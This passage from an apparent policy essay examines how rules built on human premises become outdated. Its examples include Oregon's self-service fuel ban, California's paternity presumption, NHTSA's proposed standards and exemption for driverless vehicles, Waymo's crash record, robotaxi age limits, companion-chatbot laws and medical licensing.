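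Oregon's legislature had added other reasons for the ban on self-service fuel over the years, including the risk of slipping on wet forecourts, help for disabled drivers and jobs for young people. It allowed self-service at night in thinly populated counties from 2016 and widened the exception two years later. Officials also suspended the ban during emergencies. The full repeal came in August 2023, but stations in the more populous counties still had to keep attendants at half of their pumps and charge everyone the same price. New Jersey still bans self-service.

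*The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) estimated that the bans raised prices by a few cents a gallon. This adds up to a large sum across a state, but it gives each driver little reason to protest, particularly in New Jersey, where many drivers like being served. If they know what the service costs and still prefer it, they have a reason to support the ban that is unrelated to fire risk. They could still have attendants without a ban, though perhaps at fewer stations and higher prices.

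### A husband presumed to be the father

In 1872 California enacted an "indisputable" presumption that a child born to a wife living with her husband was legitimate, unless the husband was impotent. Bennett Moses infers that impotence and living apart were then the only obvious ways to know that a husband was not the father. Litigants used blood tests in paternity cases from the 1930s, but the legislature did not let such tests defeat the presumption until 1980.

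California allowed only limited challenges to the presumption that a husband was the father of his wife's child. A husband had two years from the birth to ask for tests, and a mother could ask in limited circumstances, but a man outside the marriage could not. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), tests showed a 98% probability that Michael H. was the father of a girl whose mother was married to Gerald D. Michael had lived with the child for a time and wanted to keep seeing her. The Supreme Court upheld the presumption against him by five votes to four. Justice Scalia's leading opinion treated the presumption as a policy about families, under which California could decide that biological fatherhood did not matter if inquiring into it would disrupt an intact marriage.

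If the rule exists to protect marriages and children, no test, however accurate, could make it obsolete. That was probably one of the original aims, not one that judges invented later to save the law. But it is hard to see why, under the 1872 version, a husband's impotence should matter to that aim. Bennett Moses calls the original rule arbitrary in an age of testing for this reason. The two-year window fits the aim better, though it left Michael H. with no way to prove in court what the tests had already shown.

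### Why some changes took longer

| Rule | Premise | What undid it | Who changed it | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of the vehicle (Britain) | Engines make horses bolt | Light cars; horses used to engines | Parliament, 1896 | 10 years from the first cars |
| Year and a day (England) | Nobody can prove the cause of a late death | Better medicine | Parliament, 1996 | At least 16 years |
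| Twins within 60 minutes of an airport (US) | Engines fail often | Reliable jet engines | FAA, from 1985 | 3 years from the Boeing 767 |
| Fireman on the locomotive (US) | Someone must tend the fire | Diesel engines | Arbitrators, 1963; railroads and union, 1972 | 26 to 35 years |
| No self-service petrol (Oregon) | Drivers will start fires | Safer pumps | Legislature, 2023 | About 50 years |
| Husband is the father (California) | Nobody can test paternity | Blood tests | Legislature, 1980, in part | About 45 years |

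The delays depend heavily on the starting date. Airlines began flying the Boeing 767, a twin-engine jet suited to long ocean routes, in 1982. Counting instead from the first jet airliners of the 1950s would make the FAA look about as slow as the railroads. For the year-and-a-day rule, the table counts from 1980, when an official committee conceded the medical point, though doctors could surely have made it earlier.

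Six chosen cases also cannot show how often rules become outdated, or how long an outdated rule typically lasts. These six are famous because something went wrong or somebody fought over them. A rule that an official quietly corrected within a year would probably not be on the list, nor would an outdated rule that nobody has noticed yet. The cases also differ in so many ways that any explanation of the delays is tentative.

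Unlike the other cases, the airline case had an agreed measure that bore directly on the rule's premise, the engine shutdown rate, and a single agency with the power to act on it. The FAA could use the rate to relax the limit gradually and to justify tightening it again if engines got worse. The rate alone would probably not have been enough. Decades of experience with self-service gasoline in 48 states have not ended New Jersey's ban, because no official there has the job of repealing it when the fire risk falls below some threshold. Airlines also had a strong motive to keep asking for a looser limit, since they paid for the extra fuel on every detour.

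England's experience with the year-and-a-day rule supports the same conclusion. The evidence hardly changed between 1980 and 1995, but in that time a body with authority over the whole subject reviewed the rule. Parliament abolished it little more than a year after that body reported.

Concern about jobs slowed the changes to the rules on locomotive crews and petrol stations, but it didn't save the rule that someone had to walk in front of a car, even though cars threatened cabmen's work. This may be because in 1896 almost nobody in Britain had yet lost work to a car, and manufacturers were promising a new industry. Diesel locomotives, by contrast, already had firemen, and a union defended their jobs. The railroads could remove the firemen only after accepting that most of the jobs would go as the men left them, and Oregon softened its repeal by keeping attendants at half the pumps in its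 larger counties. Reformers might have saved some years by offering such terms at the start, though the unions might not have accepted them.

A rule's second purpose caused the most trouble when people used it to justify keeping the entire rule. The 1980 committee wanted to protect defendants from very late charges, so it retained a rule that gave some killers lighter sentences because good doctors had kept their victims alive longer. Requiring the Attorney General's consent protects defendants with much less harm. Similarly, keeping attendants at some pumps serves disabled drivers without requiring attendants at all of them. California's presumption is harder to replace because its defenders value the restriction on outsiders challenging a family's account of itself.

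## Vehicle rules written for a human driver

In the United States, states license drivers, while the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles. NHTSA acknowledges that safety rules have historically assumed a human driver. In 2026 it proposed changing several standards for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. NHTSA mostly put the premises behind the old standards in writing, so they are easier to judge than New York's rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel.

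The proposed exceptions cover only vehicles without "manually operated driving controls", meaning controls that let an occupant steer or change speed. A car with both an automated driving system and a steering wheel must still meet every existing requirement, so the exceptions don't apply to Waymo's current cars, which have steering wheels. The lack of a steering wheel is a good proxy for nobody on board driving, because anyone can check it and the owner cannot easily change it.

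### Gears, wipers, tyres and brakes

Standard 102 requires a display of the gear positions where the driver can see it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) explains that a driver who picks the wrong gear, or misreads the current one, may accelerate unexpectedly and crash. In a car without manual driving controls, the automated driving system (ADS) chooses the gear and already has the information. NHTSA found no second purpose for the display, since it does not tell passengers or people nearby what the car will do next. The proposal would add one short exception and leave the rest of the standard unchanged.

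Standards 103 and 104 require equipment to defrost, wipe and wash the windscreen. NHTSA (2026) traces both to "the assumption that a person needs an unobstructed view through the windshield", and proposes to drop them for cars without manual controls. Part of that rationale remains. No one needs to see through the glass to drive these cars, but their sensors still need a clear view, and passengers must be able to get out without stepping into traffic. NHTSA would leave both matters to the manufacturer's general responsibility for safety, and warns that failing to keep sensors clear could count as a safety defect.

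That protection is looser. The defrosting standard tests whether the most important part of the windscreen is 80% clear after 20 minutes. Sensors would have no equivalent test, and defects often come to light only once the vehicles are on the road. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions that Zoox recently recalled its software over driving in heavy smoke, so poor visibility can evidently impair automated driving too.

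NHTSA has a better plan for mirrors and reversing cameras. The current camera test uses cylinders behind the vehicle. According to Sidley Austin's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, NHTSA intends to write functional requirements for detecting those cylinders when the vehicle has no human driver. A similar test for dirty or frozen sensors would preserve more of the purpose of the windscreen standards.

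The tyre placard is the simplest case. Standard 110 requires it on the "driver's side", which a car without controls doesn't have. The National Law Review explains that manufacturers could put the placard on the left instead, or ask NHTSA to approve another place. Overloaded tyres are dangerous whoever is driving, so the requirement stays and only its wording changes.

The brake proposal, published on 26 June, is the most substantial. Standard 135 requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a pedal within a passenger's reach could be dangerous, because someone might press it and interfere with the ADS. NHTSA would drop the requirement for manual controls but keep the stopping distances. For a car without a pedal, the measurement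 would begin when the ADS transmits the electronic command to brake, instead of when a foot applies force to the pedal.

Several smaller requirements also lose their original rationale. The brake warning light must currently be visible to the driver, and NHTSA's proposal would require it to be visible to every passenger. The parking brake must currently work by friction because it once had to serve as an emergency brake. NHTSA would remove the friction requirement for all vehicles but still require the brake to hold a car for five minutes on a 20% slope.

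The stopping test measures the brakes but not the decision to use them. That made sense when the driver was a person whom a state had examined and licensed. An ADS that brakes perfectly on command could pass the test even if it never noticed a child in the road. NHTSA accepts this limitation in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, which describes separate work on how automated vehicles perform in real driving.

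Comments closed on 15 April for the gear display and windscreen, on 1 May for the placard (NHTSA), and on 26 August for the brakes, after NHTSA granted a law firm's request for another 30 days. As of December 2026, all of these changes still appear to be proposals.

A further proposal, announced on 23 October, would add blue-green lights to vehicles to show that an ADS is driving. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, explains that the lights would help other motorists identify such vehicles. Presumably, motorists could once get some information by looking at the driver. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspects that the package favours Tesla, though Zoox also builds cars without steering wheels.

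### Zoox's exemption

Until the standards change, a company can ask for an exemption under a procedure called Part 555. NHTSA can grant one on four grounds: financial hardship, a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. It must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. Except in hardship cases, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period.

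On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. It runs until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreens, mirrors, lights and brakes. NHTSA granted it on the ground of equal overall safety (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*), or 5,000 in all. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year, so the cap could soon limit deployment. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides.

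The finding of equal safety does not show that the vehicle drives well, because the existing standards do not test driving. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but said the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately.

NHTSA covered the gap with conditions, which are listed in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must report crashes promptly and send monthly figures on lane departures, traffic citations and ADS disengagements. It must also be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. This condition addresses the shared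 software fault from the tax example, if somebody notices it in time. The cap also limits how many vehicles one fault can affect.

### A standard for driving itself

The federal government never needed a standard for driving, because the states tested drivers. An automated driving system (ADS) makes driving part of the vehicle, so NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them in objective, practicable and repeatable ways. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to gather data for driving standards. NHTSA had planned to make its first request for public comment in October 2026. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks even a proposed rule is far off and doubts that the current administration will finish one.

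The tests will be hard to write because an ADS has to handle situations that NHTSA has not listed, and a company could tune its software to pass the listed ones. A brake test, by contrast, repeats one manoeuvre on a dry track. The American driving test also samples only a few minutes of driving, but examiners can assume that a candidate who stops for one school bus will recognise the next. Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin suggests that examiners should not assume the same of software.

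On the day NHTSA proposed the brake changes, it gave up one source of evidence by withdrawing AV STEP, a planned voluntary programme that would have offered companies possible exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA expected few carmakers to join because they had found the reporting too burdensome. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted the programme made compulsory. NHTSA still collects crash reports from every operator, and it intends to use Zoox's monthly reports in writing a national standard. This resembles the FAA's approach to twin-engined airliners, except that the FAA had a target engine shutdown rate and NHTSA has not yet chosen its measure.

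### What the crash records show

There is no agreed test of how well an ADS drives, so the best evidence is its crash record. Most of that evidence is about Waymo, which also produced most of it.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The comparison covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same cities, adjusted for unreported injuries and for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes to expect from human drivers over the same distance.

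Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the benchmark predicted. Because the numbers are small (about two crashes, compared with about 13 predicted), the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%. The figures for less serious crashes are more certain because there were more of those crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, through September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury.

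Waymo's staff chose the benchmarks, and outsiders have to rely on the company for its mileage. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk people and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the average for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, whereas a crash count includes every crash in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

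None of this shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.5 deaths on average, with a 22% chance of none. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beats the national rate, or about 525 million miles with two deaths. In 2025 people died in at least two crashes in which another vehicle had run into a Waymo car, so the result also depends on which deaths one counts. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes fast rural roads where Waymo's cars had hardly driven.

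The serious-injury figures are a reason to expect fewer deaths, since the two share many causes. But these results come only from Waymo's software on the roads where Waymo used it. They are weak evidence about Zoox or Tesla, or about a future version of Waymo's software with a new fault.

### Licences, alcohol and phones

Laws aimed at drivers lose their rationale most clearly when a car has no human driver. A robotaxi passenger who has been drinking is in the same position as any taxi passenger, and needs neither a licence nor a hands-free phone. Deciding who is responsible for traffic offences is harder. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 a California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as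 the vehicle's operator for traffic offences when the system is engaged, and treats the system itself as licensed.

A driving licence certifies skill, and because a state can take it away, it also gives drivers a reason to behave. The equivalent for a robotaxi company is its permit, but suspending a permit takes a whole fleet off the road. That is a much heavier penalty than a regulator would want for one bad turn, so regulators also need fines and smaller restrictions.

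Cars that drive themselves only some of the time are harder to regulate, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with them in detail. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark in most of Waymo's comparisons.

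A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is engaged, that person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, including for speeding or dangerous driving. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds important safety information. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

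The user-in-charge keeps some of a driver's duties. The car may issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time, and immunity ends when that time runs out. The user-in-charge must therefore hold a licence and be sober, even while reading a book. They also remain responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition. If a vehicle can make a whole journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties, and everyone on board is a passenger.

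The reason for restricting phone use only partly disappears, because someone waiting for a transition demand doesn't have to watch the road but does have to notice the demand. Since 2022 Britain's Highway Code has provided for people in self-driving cars to watch the built-in screen, though the ban on hand-held phones remains. The distinction makes sense if the car can interrupt its own screen with a warning but can't interrupt the phone. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so most of this scheme has not yet been used in real traffic.

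### A triangle behind the truck

According to Truck Driver News, an American truck driver who stops on the roadside must turn on the hazard flashers at once and put out warning devices within ten minutes. The devices, usually three reflective triangles, warn approaching traffic of the stopped truck, which is just as dangerous without a driver. But the rule assumes that someone can get out and place them along the road. Read literally, it requires a driverless truck to carry a person in case it breaks down. Some legislators want to require this explicitly.

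Waymo and the truck developer Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. In December 2024 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking firms, refused, and Aurora sued. According to FMCSA (2024), the request also covered other companies and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". A regulator could reasonably hesitate to approve lights that nobody had fully specified.

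In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver, and the company said it would drop the case, Truck Drivers US reported. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption that other carriers could use after notifying the agency (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption*, 2026). FMCSA granted a five-year exemption in October 2026. Autonomous trucking companies welcomed it, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, questioned whether the beacons were safe (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, 2026). The administration had changed between the refusal and the waiver, which may have mattered as much as any new evidence.

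A warning beacon on the cab can start as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to risk their life walking beside traffic to switch it on. But a triangle can be placed away from the truck to warn drivers earlier. On a divided highway, the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, which gives a driver at 65 miles an hour about two extra seconds. Near a bend or the top of a hill, the rule calls for a triangle up to 500 feet away, so that drivers see it before they can see the truck. A beacon on the cab cannot give that early warning. The beacon also needs power, which a badly damaged truck may not have.

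So the beacon is probably better on a straight road and worse just beyond a bend. A rule based on its purpose would require a warning at a certain distance within a certain time, by any method. The operator of a driverless truck could then comply by using beacons in most places, and elsewhere by choosing where the truck stops or sending someone quickly.

### Watching the driver in Europe

The European Union has meanwhile added a rule for human drivers. Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold there has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. It typically uses a camera to follow the driver's gaze. Above 50 kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who looks away from the road, such as at a phone in their lap, for about three and a half seconds. At lower speeds the limit is six seconds. The system must not identify the driver's face or keep recordings longer than necessary.

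This is close to the kind of camera that would weaken the case for New York's one-hand rule. Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, since a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, but it is a much better one than a hand on the wheel. False alarms are the main drawback, because drivers who find the warnings annoying will switch them off where they can.

The EU's premise that people get distracted still holds in a car that a person drives. It may hold more strongly in a car that steers itself under supervision, because the driver has less to do but must watch just as closely. A car that drives itself but may hand back control needs to monitor whether the person can take over, and the same EU regulation provides for systems that check this. The camera loses its purpose only when nobody on board can drive, though a robotaxi company may still want one to see whether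 a passenger is ill or has left a bag behind.

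## Age limits

Age limits rest on two premises. One is that people below or above a certain age lack the skill to do something safely. The other is that young people need protection from others or from their own choices. A minimum driving age relies on both. An automated driving system can make the first irrelevant without changing the second.

### Driving at 16, riding at 18

The skill premise is sound for ordinary cars. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety calculated in 2017 that American drivers aged 16 and 17 were in about 3.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 1.2 for drivers in their thirties. The rate was lowest for drivers in their sixties and rose to about 3.9 for those over 80, partly because they are more likely to die in a crash that a younger person would survive. Drivers over 80 had fewer than a third as many crashes of all severities per mile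 as the 16- and 17-year-olds.

Teenage drivers crash more partly because they are inexperienced, as beginners of any age crash more. California therefore lets 16-year-olds drive alone but, for the first year, generally requires an older licensed driver in the car when they drive late at night or carry passengers under 20.

A passenger's age does not affect how well a robotaxi drives. For an 85-year-old who has given up driving, this removes the whole case for an age limit. Children still need protection, and California relies on that need to justify barring 16-year-olds from riding alone in a Waymo. A 16-year-old with a licence may still drive across San Francisco alone, although crash risk by itself would be a reason to restrict the driving rather than the ride.

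### California's ban on riding alone

In 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, required robotaxi companies to plan how they would let only adults charter their vehicles. Waymo asked CPUC to use the same wording in its 2020 rules for paid services, which would have allowed a parent to book a ride for a child. CPUC refused in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), which states that "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied", regardless of who chartered the vehicle. CPUC said Waymo's wording would create a loophole for adults to send minors off alone. That explains why the ban has to cover rides that parents book, but not what harm it is meant to prevent.

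California had long barred most carriers from taking unaccompanied minors, but in December 2024 CPUC set new conditions for human-driven ride-hail companies that wanted to carry them. The conditions, listed in CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, include background checks, driver training, safe pick-up and drop-off, and live tracking by parents. Several of them assume that the child is alone with an adult stranger. A robotaxi replaces the stranger's driving and also removes the stranger from the car. A New York Times report, reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), says that for most parents who use the robotaxi service, the main attraction is that there is no driver who might be drunk or predatory.

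But the driver was also the only responsible adult in the car. *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl 2026) reports that in June 2026 young people climbed partly out of the windows of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica, and that a witness thought one boy was only eight or nine. A human driver would probably have pulled over at once. A driver can also notice that a child is ill, or refuse to leave one on a deserted street. In 2016 Uber told the CPUC that a driver who found an unaccompanied minor in an unsafe place might reasonably decide to take the child home and report the trip afterwards. A similar problem arises when software detects a lone minor halfway through a ride, because ending the trip to enforce the ban could put the child in more danger than finishing it.

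A breakdown is also worse for a child than for an adult. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and the company suspended its service that evening. Not all of the stops were related to dark traffic lights, and the cars resolved more than 96% of the stops by driving on. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that a 14-year-old who had expected to take a Waymo home from a shopping centre couldn't book one and spent an hour and a half on public transport instead.

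The driving risk is smaller but has not disappeared. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) reported in November that the order followed what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2025, Waymo introduced accounts for riders aged 14 to 17 in Phoenix, Arizona, each linked to a parent or guardian. It says hundreds of families use them every week. The following month, CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking that included unaccompanied minors. San Francisco's county transportation authority advised keeping the ban on minors riding alone because the industry was so young. In January 2026, Waymo asked CPUC to lift the ban, arguing that the risks were much like those on public transport or in a ride-hail car and that each operator should choose its own minimum age. It expected to offer Californians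 the same service as in Phoenix.

Many California parents had already put the app on their children's phones and found that Waymo seldom caught them. This is the first of Salvador's four routes to obsolescence, in which people stop obeying a rule. Disobeying the rule may also make the rides less safe, because a 14-year-old using a parent's account has none of the safeguards of a teen account and looks like an adult customer to Waymo's support staff, at least until somebody checks the camera.

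In March, the California Gig Workers Union asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit and fine the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026). A driver quoted in the union's news release objected that if something went wrong, minors would have "no one there to protect them". Daily Journal's *Complaint alleges Waymo illegally transported minors in driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a union complaint on 20 March, and four bodies within the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a formal case a week later.

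CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) sets out both sides. SEIU alleges a danger to its members and their children, but the first injury it lists is competition with members who drive for ride-hail companies. Waymo admits that unaccompanied minors have used its cars, but argues that the binding paragraph of the 2020 decision only stops minors from chartering a vehicle, not from riding in one. The argument has some force because the paragraph does mention chartering. However, Waymo asked for that rule in 2020 and CPUC refused, and as recently as January it was asking CPUC to lift "the prohibition on the transportation of unaccompanied minors". Waymo also accuses SEIU's drivers of carrying minors illegally.

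On 14 August, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan, a larger service area and a new vehicle, but did not relax the ban on unaccompanied minors. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) describes the relevant safeguards as measures to keep these minors out: age requirements for accounts, detection inside the car, and penalties for customers who break the terms of service.

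Both proceedings were still open in early December 2026. In the SEIU case, opening briefs were due on 7 December and replies on 23 December, with a decision due within 60 days after that unless the judge wanted more evidence. One issue in that case is whether SEIU's demands belong in the rulemaking instead. In the rulemaking, the proposed *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) leaves unaccompanied minors for later. CPUC has framed the question as what additional qualifications, reporting and safety protocols a robotaxi should need to carry them, which suggests that it is at least considering allowing this with conditions.

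That seems the better approach. The absence of an adult is a reason for caution, but a much stronger one for an eight-year-old than for a 17-year-old who could legally drive the same route. NHTSA set its age limit for Zoox at eight, perhaps because younger children need help with seats and belts. CPUC could require live tracking, background checks for staff who deal with minors, and a maximum time for an adult to reach a stranded child. It should also compare robotaxis with how teenagers would otherwise travel, such as by bus or in a car driven by a friend who has just passed the driving test. Waymo could supply part of the evidence by publishing incidents per ride for its teen accounts in Phoenix.

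### When pilots must retire

Upper age limits are usually based on concerns about skill and health. American airline pilots must stop flying for the major carriers at 65, a limit that was 60 from 1960 until Congress raised it in 2007. Its premise is that the risks of sudden incapacity and gradual decline increase with age, and that medical examinations cannot reliably identify pilots who are no longer safe.

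Automation affects the risks of sudden incapacity and gradual decline differently. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, and a similar system in an airliner would make sudden incapacity less dangerous, though airliners already carry a second pilot for that purpose. But because autopilots do most of the routine flying, pilots are needed most when something unusual happens and they must take over quickly. If age slows that response, automation could make the age limit more important. Better simulator tests would do more to weaken the case for the limit, because they could identify the pilots who had declined.

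### An age limit for each person

If testing individuals became cheap enough, the law might not need a common age limit. Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat make this case in *Personalized Law* (2021). They propose that lawmakers keep a single goal, such as an acceptable level of danger on the roads, and let algorithms use personal data to set each person's rule to meet that goal. A cautious teenager might qualify to drive at 15 and a reckless one at 19. The same method could set individual ages for buying alcohol or making contracts.

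A hypothetical example shows the appeal of assessing people individually. Suppose 80 out of 100 people aged 16 would drive safely enough and 20 would not. A driving age of 16 would admit all 20 unsafe drivers, while a driving age of 18 would make the 80 safe ones wait. An assessment that is right 85% of the time for both groups would admit 68 safe drivers and three unsafe ones. It would also turn away 12 safe drivers, who would be harder to console than if a uniform age limit had excluded them, because the state would have told each of them personally that they were dangerous.

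The most serious objection is that giving two classmates different legal rights because of a prediction is unequal. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that a uniform age is also unequal, since it restricts careful teenagers because others are reckless, and that treating people according to relevant differences is a kind of equality. This reply is more convincing when the relevant difference is how somebody drives than when the algorithm relies on sex or neighbourhood. Young men have more fatal crashes than young women, so an accurate prediction would tend to make boys wait longer. Lawmakers could forbid such data or correct the results for each group, as Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest, but the predictions would then lose some of the accuracy that justified them.

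Privacy is a second difficulty, because the state would need detailed records of people's behaviour. Companies already collect such data, and the law can restrict its use. Car insurers, for example, offer discounts to customers who let them monitor their driving. But those customers can usually choose another policy, while people who need a licence can get one only from the state.

People might also game the system, for instance by driving gently until the monitoring stopped. Ben-Shahar and Porat think this would be hard to do if the algorithm drew on many kinds of data. Some gaming would be welcome, since a teenager who practises careful driving to get a licence sooner may become a better driver. Monitoring could continue after the licence is granted, though that would make the privacy problem worse.

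Finally, a fixed age limit such as 16 is easy for everyone to remember. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that a phone or a car could show each person which rule applies to them. This is convincing for driving, because a police officer already checks a licence rather than guessing the driver's age. It is weaker where other people need to know the rule to plan around it.

Deciding whether a child can ride in a robotaxi requires much less administration, because a parent who knows the child already judges each case individually. But parents can't judge how a fleet will behave in a power cut, so a regulator would still have to set conditions for the company.

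### New limits for companion chatbots

Lawmakers are adding age limits for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, because of a risk that AI creates. They assume that young people are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot or follow dangerous advice from it. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

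Such cases are a good reason to act, but they don't show how common serious harm is. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Most of them presumably came to no serious harm, and some may have found it useful. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, for a related reason. He said its terms were so broad that it might amount to a ban.

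The law Newsom signed instead, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and does not set a minimum age. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Because these extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, companies have some reason not to find out how old their users are.

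Other governments have set stricter limits. A 2025 Italian law requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to use age checks to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from under-18s. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would have banned AI companions for minors and required companies to verify every user's age.

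Age is a rough proxy for vulnerability here too. A ban for under-18s excludes a steady 17-year-old and does nothing for a desperate 30-year-old. It also takes some privacy from adults, because a company cannot exclude minors without checking everyone's age. A New York law in force since November 2025 avoids both problems by covering users of every age. It requires companies to have a suicide protocol and to remind users every three hours that the companion is not human. The reminders may do little for a 13-year-old who already knows that the chatbot is a machine and prefers it to other company.

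## Licences to practise medicine

Medical licensing uses degrees, supervised training and exams as a proxy for competence. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license doctors, reasoning that almost anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's skill.

An occupational licence is state permission to do a kind of work that is illegal without it. Each licensed profession has a scope of practice, the list of acts its members may perform. Doctors may prescribe drugs, and some nurses and pharmacists may do so within limits. In January 2026 Utah announced the first state programme to let software renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

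### How bad healers drive out good ones

George Akerlof set out the standard economic argument for licensing in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is mainly about used cars but mentions doctors' licences as one remedy. Suppose half the healers in a town are good and half are bad. A visit to a good healer is worth $100 to a patient and costs the healer $70. A visit to a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60. Good healers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Once patients realise that only bad healers remain, they will pay no more than $20. A licence that excludes the bad healers lets the good ones charge between $70 and $100, and patients get care worth the price.

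This argument does not establish how hard the exam should be, or that the state must ban unlicensed practice. Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a profession which sets its own entry standard may set it too high, because scarcity raises its members' incomes. Milton Friedman preferred certification, which would let patients see who had passed the exam but still hire someone who hadn't. Defenders of a ban usually reply that patients may discover a healer's incompetence too late for the knowledge to help them, and that bad prescribing also harms other people, for example by spreading resistance to antibiotics.

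### What licences do to quality and price

The evidence that licences raise prices is stronger than the evidence that they raise quality. A 2015 White House review of many occupations found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in nine of 11 studies and with better quality in only two of 12. But most such studies compare stricter rules with looser ones, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if anybody could practise medicine.

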